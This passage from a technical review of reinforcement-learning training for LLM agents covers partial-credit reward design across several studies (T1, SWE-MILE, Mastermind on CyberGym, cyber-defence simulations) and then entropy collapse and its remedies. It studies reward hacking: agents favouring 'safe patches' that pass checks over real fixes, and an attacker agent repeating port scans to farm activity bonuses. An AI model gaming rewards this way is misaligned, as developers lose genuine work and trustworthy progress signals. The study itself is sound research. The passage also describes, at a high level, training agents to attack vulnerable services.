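The constant is the same for every task, so passing half the checks earns 0.5 on a task with twenty checks but only 0.1 on a task with four. Yang and colleagues used a fixed constant because they had given harder tasks more checks and wanted each check to represent a similar amount of work. The median task has 4 checks and the largest about 35, so a complete solution can earn from well under 0.2 to about 1.75.

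Within a single task, dividing by 20 changes only the scale. In the example, the safe patch would earn 0.40 and the real fix 0.185, so their order does not change. Across tasks, it can change how much each one contributes to the update, depending on the training method. GRPO would cancel the constant when it divides by the group's standard deviation. T1 instead used PPO with a critic and one rollout per task, and it did not rescale advantages, so a task with twenty checks could produce an advantage about five times as large as a task with four.

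The reward still arrived once, at the end, and the critic had to spread the credit over the turns. Yang and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy by its explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same value scores 0. A negative score means that subtracting the prediction adds noise instead of removing it. An untrained critic started at -33.6 and scored below zero in 30 of its first 58 recorded steps. For the main run, Yang and colleagues trained the critic in advance on another set of tasks. Its score then stayed positive and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

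A more accurate critic didn't always improve the agent. In preliminary experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, increasing the critic's learning rate from ten to twenty times the policy's raised the critic's explained variance from -39 to +0.11, but the agent's reward stayed flat. A critic learns to predict the verifier's output, so if that is almost always 0 on hard tasks, a critic that predicts 0 is accurate. The advantage is then $0 - 0 = 0$, and the agent learns nothing from the parts it got right. This result led Yang and colleagues to examine the tasks and the reward instead of the optimiser.

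### What T1 achieved

T1 started from a supervised checkpoint that solved 49.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It reached 56.2% after 10 training steps, stayed between 55% and 57% until step 60, and peaked at 64.0% at step 110. The total gain equals 13 tasks. Most of it came from medium-difficulty tasks, where the score rose from 58% to 78%. On the hard tasks, the score rose only from 30% to 33%.

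In one of the new successes, the supervised model had missed only a small step. The task was to write a single file that runs as both Python and C. The supervised model wrote a correct file but failed because it left its compiled test program in the same directory, where the verifier allowed only one file. T1 deleted the test program before finishing.

The 64.0% is the highest score among the checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested on the benchmark, so it probably overstates the gain slightly. It is also unclear how many turns each model was allowed. The paper gives a limit of 60 turns for all models, but T1 averaged 94.4 turns in evaluation, and the case studies mention limits of 100 turns for the supervised model and 500 for T1. If the main scores were measured under those unequal limits, T1's longer attempts may explain part of the difference.

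T1 is also weaker evidence about long training rollouts than its limit of more than 300 turns suggests, because the average training rollout grew from about 10 turns to only about 21.

Yang and colleagues contrast T1 with an earlier run that used a binary reward and "never exceeded its supervised baseline". But that run also used different tasks and didn't start from the supervised checkpoint.

| Run | Starting score | Tasks | Reward | Baseline | Best score |
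|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 43.8% (original model) | TMax-15k | 0 or 1 | Untrained critic | 47.2% |
| Dense, unfiltered tasks | 49.4% (supervised) | RST-38k | $P/20$ | Pre-trained critic | 59.9% |
| T1 | 49.4% (supervised) | T1-15k | $P/20$ | Pre-trained critic | 64.0% |
| GRPO | Not stated | T1-15k | $P/20$ | Group average | 51.7% |

The binary run improved on its own starting point by 3.4 percentage points. It also lacked routing replay. Yang and colleagues acknowledge all these differences except the state of the critic, and say that isolating the effect of the reward would require a matched binary run. The verifiers in TMax-15k report only success or failure, so a dense run on the same tasks was impossible.

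The GRPO run used the same dense reward and tasks as T1. It solved 46 of the 89 tasks at both step 10 and step 20, and its training reward showed no trend. At step 10, T1 solved four more tasks than the GRPO run. This suggests that dense rewards aren't enough by themselves, although the GRPO run was short and two checkpoints are limited evidence.

### Where T1's reward caused trouble

A reward that counts passed checks gives the agent a reason to keep working as long as another check might pass. In the experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, rollouts kept getting longer. Yang and colleagues tried to stop this by subtracting a length penalty from the reward, but the number of turns still grew past 50. For T1, they dropped the penalty and monitored the length, which levelled off.

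They list two failed shaping variants among their results but describe them only briefly. An earlier version of the reward gave full credit for a solution and otherwise at most 0.4, in proportion to the share of checks passed:

$$r = \max\left(b,\; 0.4\,\frac{P}{T}\right)$$

Here $b$ is 1 for a complete solution and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the number of checks. In the example, the formula would still reward the safe patch more than the real fix, with 0.32 against an average of 0.21. Yang and colleagues keep the formula for comparison but give no score for it.

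Rollouts can also get longer because of a configuration error. In one run, a faulty setting caused 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarise its own history to fail. The agent forgot what it had done and repeated it, and the average rollout grew from 22 turns to 30. A length penalty would have penalised the agent for extra turns that the faulty setting caused.

T1's average reward is a poor guide to its ability. The reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then hardly changed, but the benchmark score rose by about seven points after that. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent was passing different checks rather than more of them. Passing the last check of a task adds only 0.05 to the reward, but it turns a failure into a success on the benchmark.

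They guarded against easily earned partial credit mainly by choosing tasks carefully. A language model audited each task and rejected it if the verifier was too weak to confirm that the goal was met, if the tests leaked information, or if a shortcut could earn the reward.

### Progress rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of partial credit can never change which policy is best. It requires a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which is a number that says how promising a state looks. Each step then earns an extra reward for the change in potential:

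$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole rollout of $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the task is over, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and can't change their ranking.

Suppose the potential is the share of the ten tests that pass, starting from zero, with no discount. The safe patch earns +0.8 when the agent makes the edit and loses 0.8 when the potential resets to zero at the end of the episode, so it gains nothing. The real fix still earns its average of 0.10 from the final result. Without the reset, the safe patch would keep its 0.8, and the shaping would become an ordinary dense reward.

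This protection limits how much the method can help. Under GRPO, which adds up each rollout's rewards, every rollout of a task would receive the same extra amount, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. An algorithm that credits each turn with the rewards that follow it would use

$$R - \Phi(s_t)$$

with no discount, which has the same form as the result minus a critic's prediction. The potential is then a baseline that someone has written by hand. A good one makes the updates less noisy, but the average update stays the same, so it is still zero for an agent that never succeeds. A method that looks only a few turns ahead can gain more from shaping early on, before its critic has learned to account for the potential.

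### Milestones for software repair

This theorem inspired Cui and colleagues' SWE-MILE, which rewards an agent for finding the right files and for making target tests pass. But they don't reset the potential at the end, they pass part of each change back to earlier turns, and they add the credit directly to the advantage instead of to the reward. The 1999 guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the method's safety depends on keeping the weights small.

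The tests have a weight of 0.2. Suppose the ten tests in the example are all target tests, and one of 16 attempts succeeds. A failed attempt with the safe patch then has an ordinary advantage of about -0.07. The patch itself gets another 0.16 for passing eight tests, so its total credit is about 0.09 and the update reinforces it. A working fix gets about 1.2. If three or more of the 16 attempts succeed, the total credit for the safe patch is negative.

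Partial credit can also mislead when it counts tests that passed before the agent changed anything. Cui and colleagues note that repair tasks often have ten or even a hundred times as many of these tests as target tests. With 99 such tests and one target test, rewarding the share of all tests passed would give an agent 0.99 for changing nothing. SWE-MILE avoids this by giving credit only for target tests.

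Cui and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 repair tasks, with 16 attempts per task and up to 200 turns per attempt.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| SWE-MILE without milestones | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE without test milestones | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
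| SWE-MILE without file milestones | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

The fairest comparison is with the version without milestones, because the GRPO run also calculated its advantages differently. The milestones added 4.4 points on one benchmark and 4.6 on the other, and the agent used about 30% fewer turns. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a run, which may inflate the results for all the methods. Raising either weight too far lowered the scores, and a large weight on the tests lowered them the most.

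Cui and colleagues discarded any repair group whose attempts all had the same result, so these gains didn't come from tasks on which every attempt failed. The milestones only helped to distinguish between turns where the final result already gave a signal. They also tried GiGPO, defining a state loosely by the number of passed tests and the relevant files seen. It scored 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as GRPO.

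For building whole repositories, SWE-MILE counts the number of tests passed rather than the share, because one test in a thousand would barely change the share. It caps the credit for any single turn at three tests gained or six lost. On NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of work, a 35-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% before training, 28.0% after GRPO and 33.1% after SWE-MILE.

### Milestones for reproducing security bugs

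Security tasks rarely come with a set of tests, so developers have to define the stages themselves. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mastermind* for CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must construct an input that triggers a known bug. They trained a planner, a 35-billion-parameter model that writes a strategy of up to 2,000 tokens. A second model, which they left unchanged, carries out the strategy. For the planner, a rollout is a single action followed by a reward, so the long sequence of commands creates no problem of assigning credit within the planner's output.

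The reward depends mainly on the furthest milestone the attempt reached. Du and colleagues gave each milestone a raw value $r$ and trained on $\log(1+r)$.

| Milestone | Raw value | Reward after the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful progress | 0 | 0 |
| Found the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Constructed an input | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Submitted the input | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Server accepted the input | 4.0 | 1.61 |
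| Target program ran without crashing | 5.5 | 1.87 |
| Caused the wrong crash | 8.0 | 2.20 |
| Reproduced the target bug | 12.0 | 2.57 |

Du and colleagues intended the last step to dominate the reward, and in the raw values it does. But the logarithm reduces that step's reward from 4.0 to 0.37, slightly less than the reward for finding the vulnerable code. A strategy that always causes the wrong crash earns 86% of the full reward. A strategy that either triggers the right bug or gets no further than an accepted input earns more on average only if it triggers the bug more than about 62% of the time.

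The planner seems to have avoided this problem. Du and colleagues tested it on 200 new tasks, with three models carrying out the strategies and up to eight attempts allowed per task.

| Model carrying out the strategy | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 58.5% | 71.0% |

Across the three models, tasks that ended in the wrong crash fell from 62 to 35. To cause any crash in a complex program, the agent may have to learn much of what it needs to cause the right one. The planner practised only with GPT-5.4 mini, so the gains with the other two models show that its strategies transfer. But the planner also had supervised training before reinforcement learning, so the gains can't be credited to the milestone reward alone.

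Du and colleagues say the final verdict is too sparse a reward for GRPO, but they didn't train with that reward, and their results cast some doubt on the claim. GPT-5.4 mini without a planner solved 85 of the 200 test tasks at least once in eight independent attempts. If the training tasks were similar, about two fifths of the groups of eight would have contained a success. Most of those would probably have contained a failure too, giving GRPO a difference in reward to learn from.

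Milestones can also make up for a faulty final check. On three of the test tasks, even the benchmark's own solutions crashed both the vulnerable and the repaired program, so the verifier rejected them. An agent learns nothing from a sparse reward on such a task, but it can still earn milestone rewards for getting close.

### When the sparse reward wins

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of sparse and dense rewards in security. Its agents are small neural networks, not language models, and they defend simulated computer networks. In each episode of 100 steps, an attacker tries to spread from machine to machine while the agent scans, restores machines or places decoys. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting, then measured how many machines were compromised at each step.

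| Reward at each step | Average compromised machines |
|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| +1 if none is compromised, -1 if all are | 2.00 |
| -1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 |
| -1 for each compromised machine, plus penalties for costly actions | 6.21 |
| -1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 |

These are averages for networks of 2 to 50 machines. In the largest network, when the attacker always moved first, all 25 agents trained on each of the two sparse rewards that included a +1 found the best possible strategy, while none of the agents trained on dense rewards did.

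The results were closer in a more realistic simulation with several subnetworks. Agents trained with the +1 reward left an average of 1.29 machines compromised, compared with 1.41 for agents trained with the simulation's usual dense reward. Against the +1 agents, the attacker gained full control of important machines much less often, but it disrupted the main operational server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. The usual reward penalises that disruption most heavily, so which agent is better depends partly on how much the server matters.

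The sparse reward in these experiments is very different from a flag at the end of a challenge because the network is secure when the episode begins. The defender can earn +1 from the first step and has to learn to keep earning it. Bates and colleagues give this as a reason for their result and don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general. The reward for avoiding total compromise did worst partly because it gives less and less information as the defender improves. An attacking agent has the opposite problem because it starts far from the flag and may never receive a reward.

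### Bonuses for activity

A student project at Stanford University trained a 9-billion-parameter model to attack a network of four containers running real, vulnerable services, while a second agent tried to secure them. Each container held a user flag and a root flag. Early versions of the reward included bonuses for intermediate steps. The attacker ran port scans repeatedly to collect the bonus for valid commands, or stopped once it had stolen some passwords. Kong and colleagues' bonus for valid commands has the same weakness, but their limit of eight turns kept the effect small.

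The agent captured a root flag only after the students removed these bonuses. They kept a small reward for command quality and a penalty for repeated scans, but otherwise rewarded the agent only for reaching a new stage of the attack. The trained agent stole passwords in 71% of episodes and captured a user flag in 21%, compared with 5% and 2% without training. It captured one root flag. Its average reward was still lower than the untrained model's, because real attacks failed more often than harmless scans. These figures come from one short training run.

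Checkpoints that require a real result are harder to exploit than bonuses for activity, but someone has to define and verify them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used checkpoints to measure agents, not to train them. They drew them from public write-ups of ten CTF challenges, and examples include obtaining a first shell or recovering a password. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag in any challenge, so all of them would have scored zero on flags alone. The checkpoints showed that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost.

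To score the attempts automatically, one language model summarised the record and another decided which checkpoints the agent had reached. Agreement with human raters depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best pair of models scored 0.72, close to the 0.78 between human raters. All four judges scored below zero when they used one model's summaries. Such errors would be more serious in training than in evaluation, because the agent would learn from every wrong verdict.

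A write-up also usually describes only one way to solve a challenge. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no alternative solutions in the attempts they checked by hand, but a stronger agent might find one that skips several checkpoints. A training reward based on those checkpoints would favour the longer route, unless the flag was worth much more than all the checkpoints together.

### Reconciling the results

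The number of attempts per task affects how much partial credit can help. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 attempts, which almost always contained a success after the first few steps, and their sparse reward scored 1.8 points higher than the dense one. Zhou and colleagues made a single update from six attempts per task. The sparse reward gave no signal in about a third of their groups, and dense credit spread evenly did better. These results are compatible, since a dense reward adds little where success is already common but can still mislead.

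A critic removes the need for a group, but Yang and colleagues found that it still can't detect progress that the reward leaves out. A critic and partial credit may therefore work best together on very hard tasks. T1 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because it lacks a matched run with a binary reward. A critic also doesn't correct a misleading score. If the safe patch earns more on average than the real fix, an accurate critic will predict that, and the agent will still learn to write safe patches.

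Whether partial credit steers learning toward a solution depends mostly on how easily an agent can earn it without getting closer to one. The Stanford agent collected credit for valid commands and repeated scans, which take almost no effort, instead of attacking. Credit for audited checks, target tests and crashes is harder to earn, and the agents trained on it also solved more tasks completely.

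The threshold from the first example suggests that, before training, developers can check whether the attempts with the highest partial scores resemble unfinished solutions or shortcuts. During training, they can track complete successes separately from the reward. If the average reward rises while complete successes stay flat, the agent is probably learning to collect partial credit. For a CTF, checkpoints that a program can confirm, such as a separate flag for ordinary user access, would give some of the benefit of partial credit without a language model as judge.

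## Why do agents stop exploring, and what prevents it?

A reward, whether sparse or dense, can only reinforce behaviour that appears in a rollout. As training goes on, the rollouts become more alike, so there are fewer new approaches for the reward to reinforce. Researchers track this with policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. Entropy collapse is their term for entropy falling so far that the agent hardly varies its behaviour.

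### Why training narrows the model's choices

Suppose that at one point in a repair, the agent searches for the function's name 90% of the time and reads the changelog 10% of the time. Searching leads to success in 40% of attempts, and reading the changelog in 20%. The average success rate is 38%, so searching has an advantage of +0.02 and reading the changelog has an advantage of -0.18. Training therefore makes searching even more common, and entropy falls. If the success rates were swapped, training would make reading the changelog more common, and entropy would rise.

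The general rule concerns logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If an update changes the logit of each option in proportion to its advantage, with step size $\eta$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \, \operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(a \mid s),\; A(s,a)\right)$$

The covariance is positive when the more likely options tend to be the better ones. It is +0.04 in the example and would be -0.04 if the success rates were swapped. A capable model already gives good actions a higher probability than bad ones in most situations, so the covariance is usually positive and entropy usually falls.

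*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, gave this explanation for reasoning tasks with a single answer. The experiments covered eleven open models from four families and three training algorithms, all without a KL penalty. Entropy dropped almost at once and kept falling towards zero. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, it had fallen by 73%, and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gain. *The Entropy Mechanism* fits the relation between score $R$ and entropy $H$ with

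$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score reaches its ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. For a model that starts with an entropy of 0.3, a 73% fall uses up about 76% of the gain that the formula allows, which agrees with the measured figure. If the relation held everywhere, a model could improve only by giving up entropy, and would stop improving when it had none left.

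### Can a model improve without losing entropy?

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that it can in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied the training method. Each of the last four versions in the table differs in one way from the version with four updates per batch.

| Training | Entropy | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, at least one success in 64 | LiveCodeBench, one attempt |
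|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| No tokens with negative advantage | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 10.9% |
| No tokens with positive advantage | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 3.6% |

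With the adaptive bonus, the model kept most of its original entropy and scored slightly higher in a single attempt than the model whose entropy had collapsed. The advantage was larger with 64 attempts because the higher-entropy model's answers were more varied.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models with the lowest entropy did best in a single attempt (the correlation between entropy and score was -0.89). None of these models had trained on code, so this is weak evidence about exploration during coding training, but it does show that higher entropy is not always better.

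The last two rows help explain the collapse. When a token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers that of every alternative. Likely tokens appear in rollouts most often, so they get this increase most often. Tokens with a negative advantage have the opposite effect. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, entropy also fell faster with more updates per batch, and it ended lower when the training problems were fewer or less varied. The last point matters for agents because they often train on small sets of tasks, such as the 90 in Pu and colleagues' AppWorld experiment.

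The covariance formula has held up much better than the fitted relation that predicts the final score from entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested the formula on 44 intervals between neighbouring checkpoints and found that it predicted the direction of the change in entropy in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in its size. The formula therefore looks reliable over short stretches of training, at least in those runs.

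### Why long tasks make the loss worse

Suppose a task needs three unusual choices, and the agent makes each of them 10% of the time. One rollout in 1,000 will contain all three. If training on other tasks lowers each probability to 2%, only one in 125,000 will.

| | Each choice at 10% | Each choice at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one such choice, with two options | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Rollouts that contain all three | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 125,000 |
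| Attempts for an 80% chance of one success | about 1,600 | about 200,000 |
| Cost at $3.50 per rollout | about $5,600 | about $700,000 |

The entropy of each choice falls by 70%, roughly as much as it fell for the single-answer models in the first twelfth of their training. A task with one unusual choice would become five times harder to solve by chance, and a task with three would become 125 times harder. Larger groups and attempts that resume from a saved state also let agents explore, but they can't easily make up for a factor that large.

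*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the same effect in an agent that researches questions on the web over as many as 75 turns. An early decision determines which person or object the agent investigates and which sources it trusts, and everything it does later depends on those choices. A small loss of variety in individual decisions can therefore remove whole lines of research.

Average entropy can hide this loss. Most tokens in a coding rollout are routine, such as the rest of a file name after its first few letters, and should have almost no entropy. If the agent stops considering alternatives at the few turns where it chooses a strategy, the average over thousands of tokens may barely change.

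### Repetition in simple games

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues call one form of collapse in agents the "echo trap". They trained a 500-million-parameter model on three simple games and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. Each batch contained eight starting situations, with 16 rollouts of up to five turns for each.

Early in training, the agent in the gambling task wrote varied reasoning about what the symbols might mean and which option would pay more. Later it repeated the same phrases and made the same choice. Rewards had reinforced wording that happened to come before a success, and the model then trained on more and more copies of that wording.

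The variation in reward within a group fell before the average reward did. In the gambling task, the variation was lowest around step 70, when the average reward was still rising. The average reward peaked at step 120, and at step 170 the gradient, which determines the size of an update, suddenly became much larger. Wang and colleagues found that training rarely recovered after such a spike.

Their remedy was to train only on the situations with the most varied rewards. In the game with random movement, PPO remained stable for 100 steps without this filter and for 140 steps when they kept the top 75% of situations. It didn't collapse when they kept the top half. GRPO benefited less. The order of events may carry over to software repair, but the step numbers don't, because these tasks are far shorter and simpler.

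### Entropy that swings instead of falling

In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the main problem in agents is unstable entropy rather than low entropy. They trained agents in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and in the household simulation ALFWorld. Tasks in both can take more than 30 turns, with a reward only at the end. Under ordinary PPO, entropy in ScienceWorld swung widely while the reward stayed flat.

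Xu and colleagues gave early turns a larger entropy bonus than later ones, to encourage variety while the agent is still looking for an approach and consistency afterward. The entropy of both early and late turns hardly differed from a run with equal bonuses. The same weights produce every turn, so a change aimed at the first few turns also affects the rest.

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, observed a more regular pattern in ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with a search tool. Entropy first fell as the agents learned to write valid commands, then repeatedly rose sharply and fell again. During the rises, rewards stopped improving or fell, and the agents repeated sentences and chose product options that weren't on the page.

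Their explanation is that successful and failed attempts look very similar inside the model. An update that makes a failed attempt less likely then also makes similar successful attempts less likely. Let $c_j$ measure how closely the gradient of attempt $j$ aligns with the gradients of the whole group. The average log-probability of the group's attempts changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{j} A_j\, c_j$$

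Suppose a group has one success with an advantage of +1 and one failure with an advantage of -1. If $c$ is 0.5 for the success and 0.8 for the failure, the advantages weighted by $c$ sum to -0.3, so on average the two attempts become less likely. Probability moves from attempts the model often made to ones it rarely made, and entropy rises. This is the covariance rule from the changelog example with the opposite sign.

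As the attempts become more varied, they interfere with each other less. The agent then settles on successful behaviour again, which makes its attempts similar and restarts the cycle. Li, Im and Li measured stronger interference from failed attempts just before a rise than after it, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove that similarity was the cause.

One tested remedy, SEAL, is an extra training objective that pushes apart the model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, it added 2.8 percentage points on ALFWorld and 3.1 on WebShop. A Llama model whose training had collapsed to a 0% success rate reached 79.7% with SEAL. Interference could be a particular problem in software repair, where a correct attempt and a failed one may differ by a single line, but the experiments did not include such tasks.

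### High entropy without useful variety

An agent can also stop adapting to the task while its entropy stays high. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this template collapse. For example, a coding agent might begin every repair with a plan to explore the files, reproduce the fault and write a fix. It could keep its entropy high by wording the plan differently each time, but the plan would contain nothing specific to the bug.

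If $X$ is the task and everything the agent has seen so far, and $Z$ is its reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The first term is the mutual information, or how much the reasoning depends on the input. The second is the variety among responses to the same input, which is what entropy logs usually measure. In template collapse, the mutual information falls towards zero while the variety stays high.

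*RAGEN-2* estimates this dependence by calculating how likely each piece of reasoning would be under every task in the batch, then counting how often the task it came from gives the highest probability. With 64 tasks, generic reasoning would match its own task only 1.6% of the time. Across runs with different training settings, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were between -0.11 and -0.14. Even +0.39 is moderate, so low input dependence is a useful warning sign, but measuring it can't replace testing the agent.

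Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the problem to tasks whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. The reward then contributes almost nothing to the update, but the KL penalty and entropy bonus keep changing the model. Those terms don't depend on which answer suits which task, so they can gradually erase the differences between the model's answers to different tasks.

They tested this by sorting tasks by how much their rewards varied and training a separate model on each quarter. Success and input dependence both got steadily worse from the quarter with the most variation to the quarter with the least. A filter that kept the tasks with the most variation raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average across four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% under PPO. The gain was 3.7 points under GRPO and only 0.8 under Dr. GRPO. The filter stopped helping when at least 80% of the environment's responses were random,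 because luck then produced much of the variation.

### Letting rare actions grow

The best-known remedy is DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, which Golubev and colleagues used for their coding agent. The ordinary limit of 20% restricts rare tokens far more than common ones, because a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%.

DAPO raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token at 1% can then reach 1.28% in one batch. If it rises to the limit ten times in a row, it reaches 11.8%, compared with 6.2% under the old limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) confirms that clipping lowers entropy when it limits increases in probability and raises entropy when it limits decreases.

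The change prevented collapse in Jin and colleagues' mathematics runs, but it sets no target for entropy, which rose above its starting level. The change also has no effect when the model makes exactly one update from each fresh batch, because the ratio $\rho_t$ is then always 1 and never reaches a limit. Pu and colleagues confirmed this in their training logs.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried several remedies on a 4-billion-parameter search agent. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, the rollouts became similar, and learning stalled. Raising the upper limit only delayed the collapse.

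The version that lasted also used Clip-Cov, a method from *The Entropy Mechanism* that excludes from the update some of the tokens with the highest covariance between probability and advantage. Verma excluded about two tokens in every 10,000. The swings in entropy shrank over time, and entropy was near 0.64 at step 750. It was still falling slowly between steps 500 and 750, but accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points over the same steps. Each version was run only once.

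verl's *Recipe*, the documentation of a widely used training library, gives larger-scale results for a 32-billion-parameter model. Its average score was 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with a higher upper limit and 50.3% with Clip-Cov. A related method, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with high covariance, and it reached 52.2%.

The precise choice of tokens may not matter much. When Jin and colleagues ignored a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages, their model averaged 44.9% in mathematics, compared with 45.0% for Clip-Cov. Clip-Cov does not prevent every collapse. In another of Verma's runs, test scores improved early, but response length later collapsed.

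### Rewarding or smoothing entropy

In Verma's search agent, a small entropy bonus failed to stop entropy from collapsing, while a large one pushed the model towards random text. Verma concludes that no fixed bonus is stable, because the pressure towards lower entropy changes during training.

The adaptive bonus in Jin and colleagues' experiments avoids this because it switches on only when entropy is below a target. Its coefficient grows while entropy is too low and shrinks when entropy is high enough. With a target of 0.2, the final entropy was 0.197. The target still has to be guessed, and a good value for mathematics may be a poor one for an agent that has to write exact commands.

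Xu and colleagues' method, EPO, combines a bonus with a penalty for sudden changes. It keeps the average entropy of all earlier training steps, $\bar{H}$, and penalises any token whose entropy $H$ falls outside a band around it:

$$P = \max(0,\; \kappa_l \bar{H} - H) + \max(0,\; H - \kappa_r \bar{H})$$

The constants $\kappa_l$ and $\kappa_r$ set the edges of the band. For example, if they were 0.5 and 1.5, and the past average were 0.4, a token with an entropy of 0.1 would receive a penalty of 0.1, and one with an entropy of 0.3 would receive none. The penalty weakens over the course of training.

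| Training | ScienceWorld, 7 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38.4% | 72.3% |
| PPO with EPO | 96.8% | 73.4% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 63.3% |
| GRPO with EPO | 83.8% | 75.8% |

EPO's largest gain was 58 points, with PPO in ScienceWorld, and the other three gains ranged from about 1 to 12 points. GRPO reached 81.6% in ScienceWorld without EPO, so unstable entropy may have been a problem with that PPO setup more than with long tasks in general.

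The band also applies to every token, including those the model should be certain about. The closing bracket of a command, for example, would receive a penalty for having too little entropy. Random errors in these tokens could break commands, and even a small error rate is harmful over a hundred turns.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Another approach is to let training run normally and step in only when it gets stuck. Tai and colleagues did this with a 9-billion-parameter research agent. They compare moving averages over a window of $w$ updates and look for a clear fall in entropy while the result score $a$ stays flat:

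$$\bar{H}_{u-w} - \bar{H}_u \ge \delta_H \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\bar{a}_u - \bar{a}_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

Once both conditions have held for several checks in a row, the system restores an earlier checkpoint and its optimiser state, raises the entropy bonus to 0.005, and lowers the learning rate by a quarter. The second condition prevents a false alarm when entropy falls because the agent is improving.

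In their main run, Tai and colleagues returned to step 20 and trained again to step 25. Entropy recovered, and the validation score was higher than when they first trained past step 20. However, they changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so either could be responsible. The final validation also allowed 75 turns, whereas the main evaluation allowed 50. The agent scored 42.3% with 75 turns and 35.7% with 50, so part of the apparent recovery could come from the extra turns.

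A rollback discards the training done since the checkpoint. For this agent, generating the rollouts took an average of 25 minutes per step after the first five steps, so rolling back five steps loses about two hours. Continuing to train an agent that has stopped exploring would waste more time. A rollback can restore only the variety that the checkpoint still had, so developers need to save checkpoints often enough to have one from before the collapse.

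### Holding the model near its starting point

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld twice with otherwise identical settings, once with a KL anchor (a penalty for diverging from the original model) and once without. This is the clearest comparison of the two approaches.

| | With anchor | Without anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy late in training | 0.217 | 0.038 |
| Score on 60 development tasks | 87.3% | 81.6% |
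| Standard test, average of four runs | 79.5% | 72.5% |

The two agents learned at almost the same rate for the first half of training. After about step 70 of 90, entropy collapsed in the run without the anchor and its development score stopped rising. By then the agent was succeeding on nearly all its training attempts, so few groups still contained both successes and failures. The 5.7-point difference on the development tasks is three or four tasks. The test difference of about 12 of 168 tasks is stronger evidence, but each version was trained only once.

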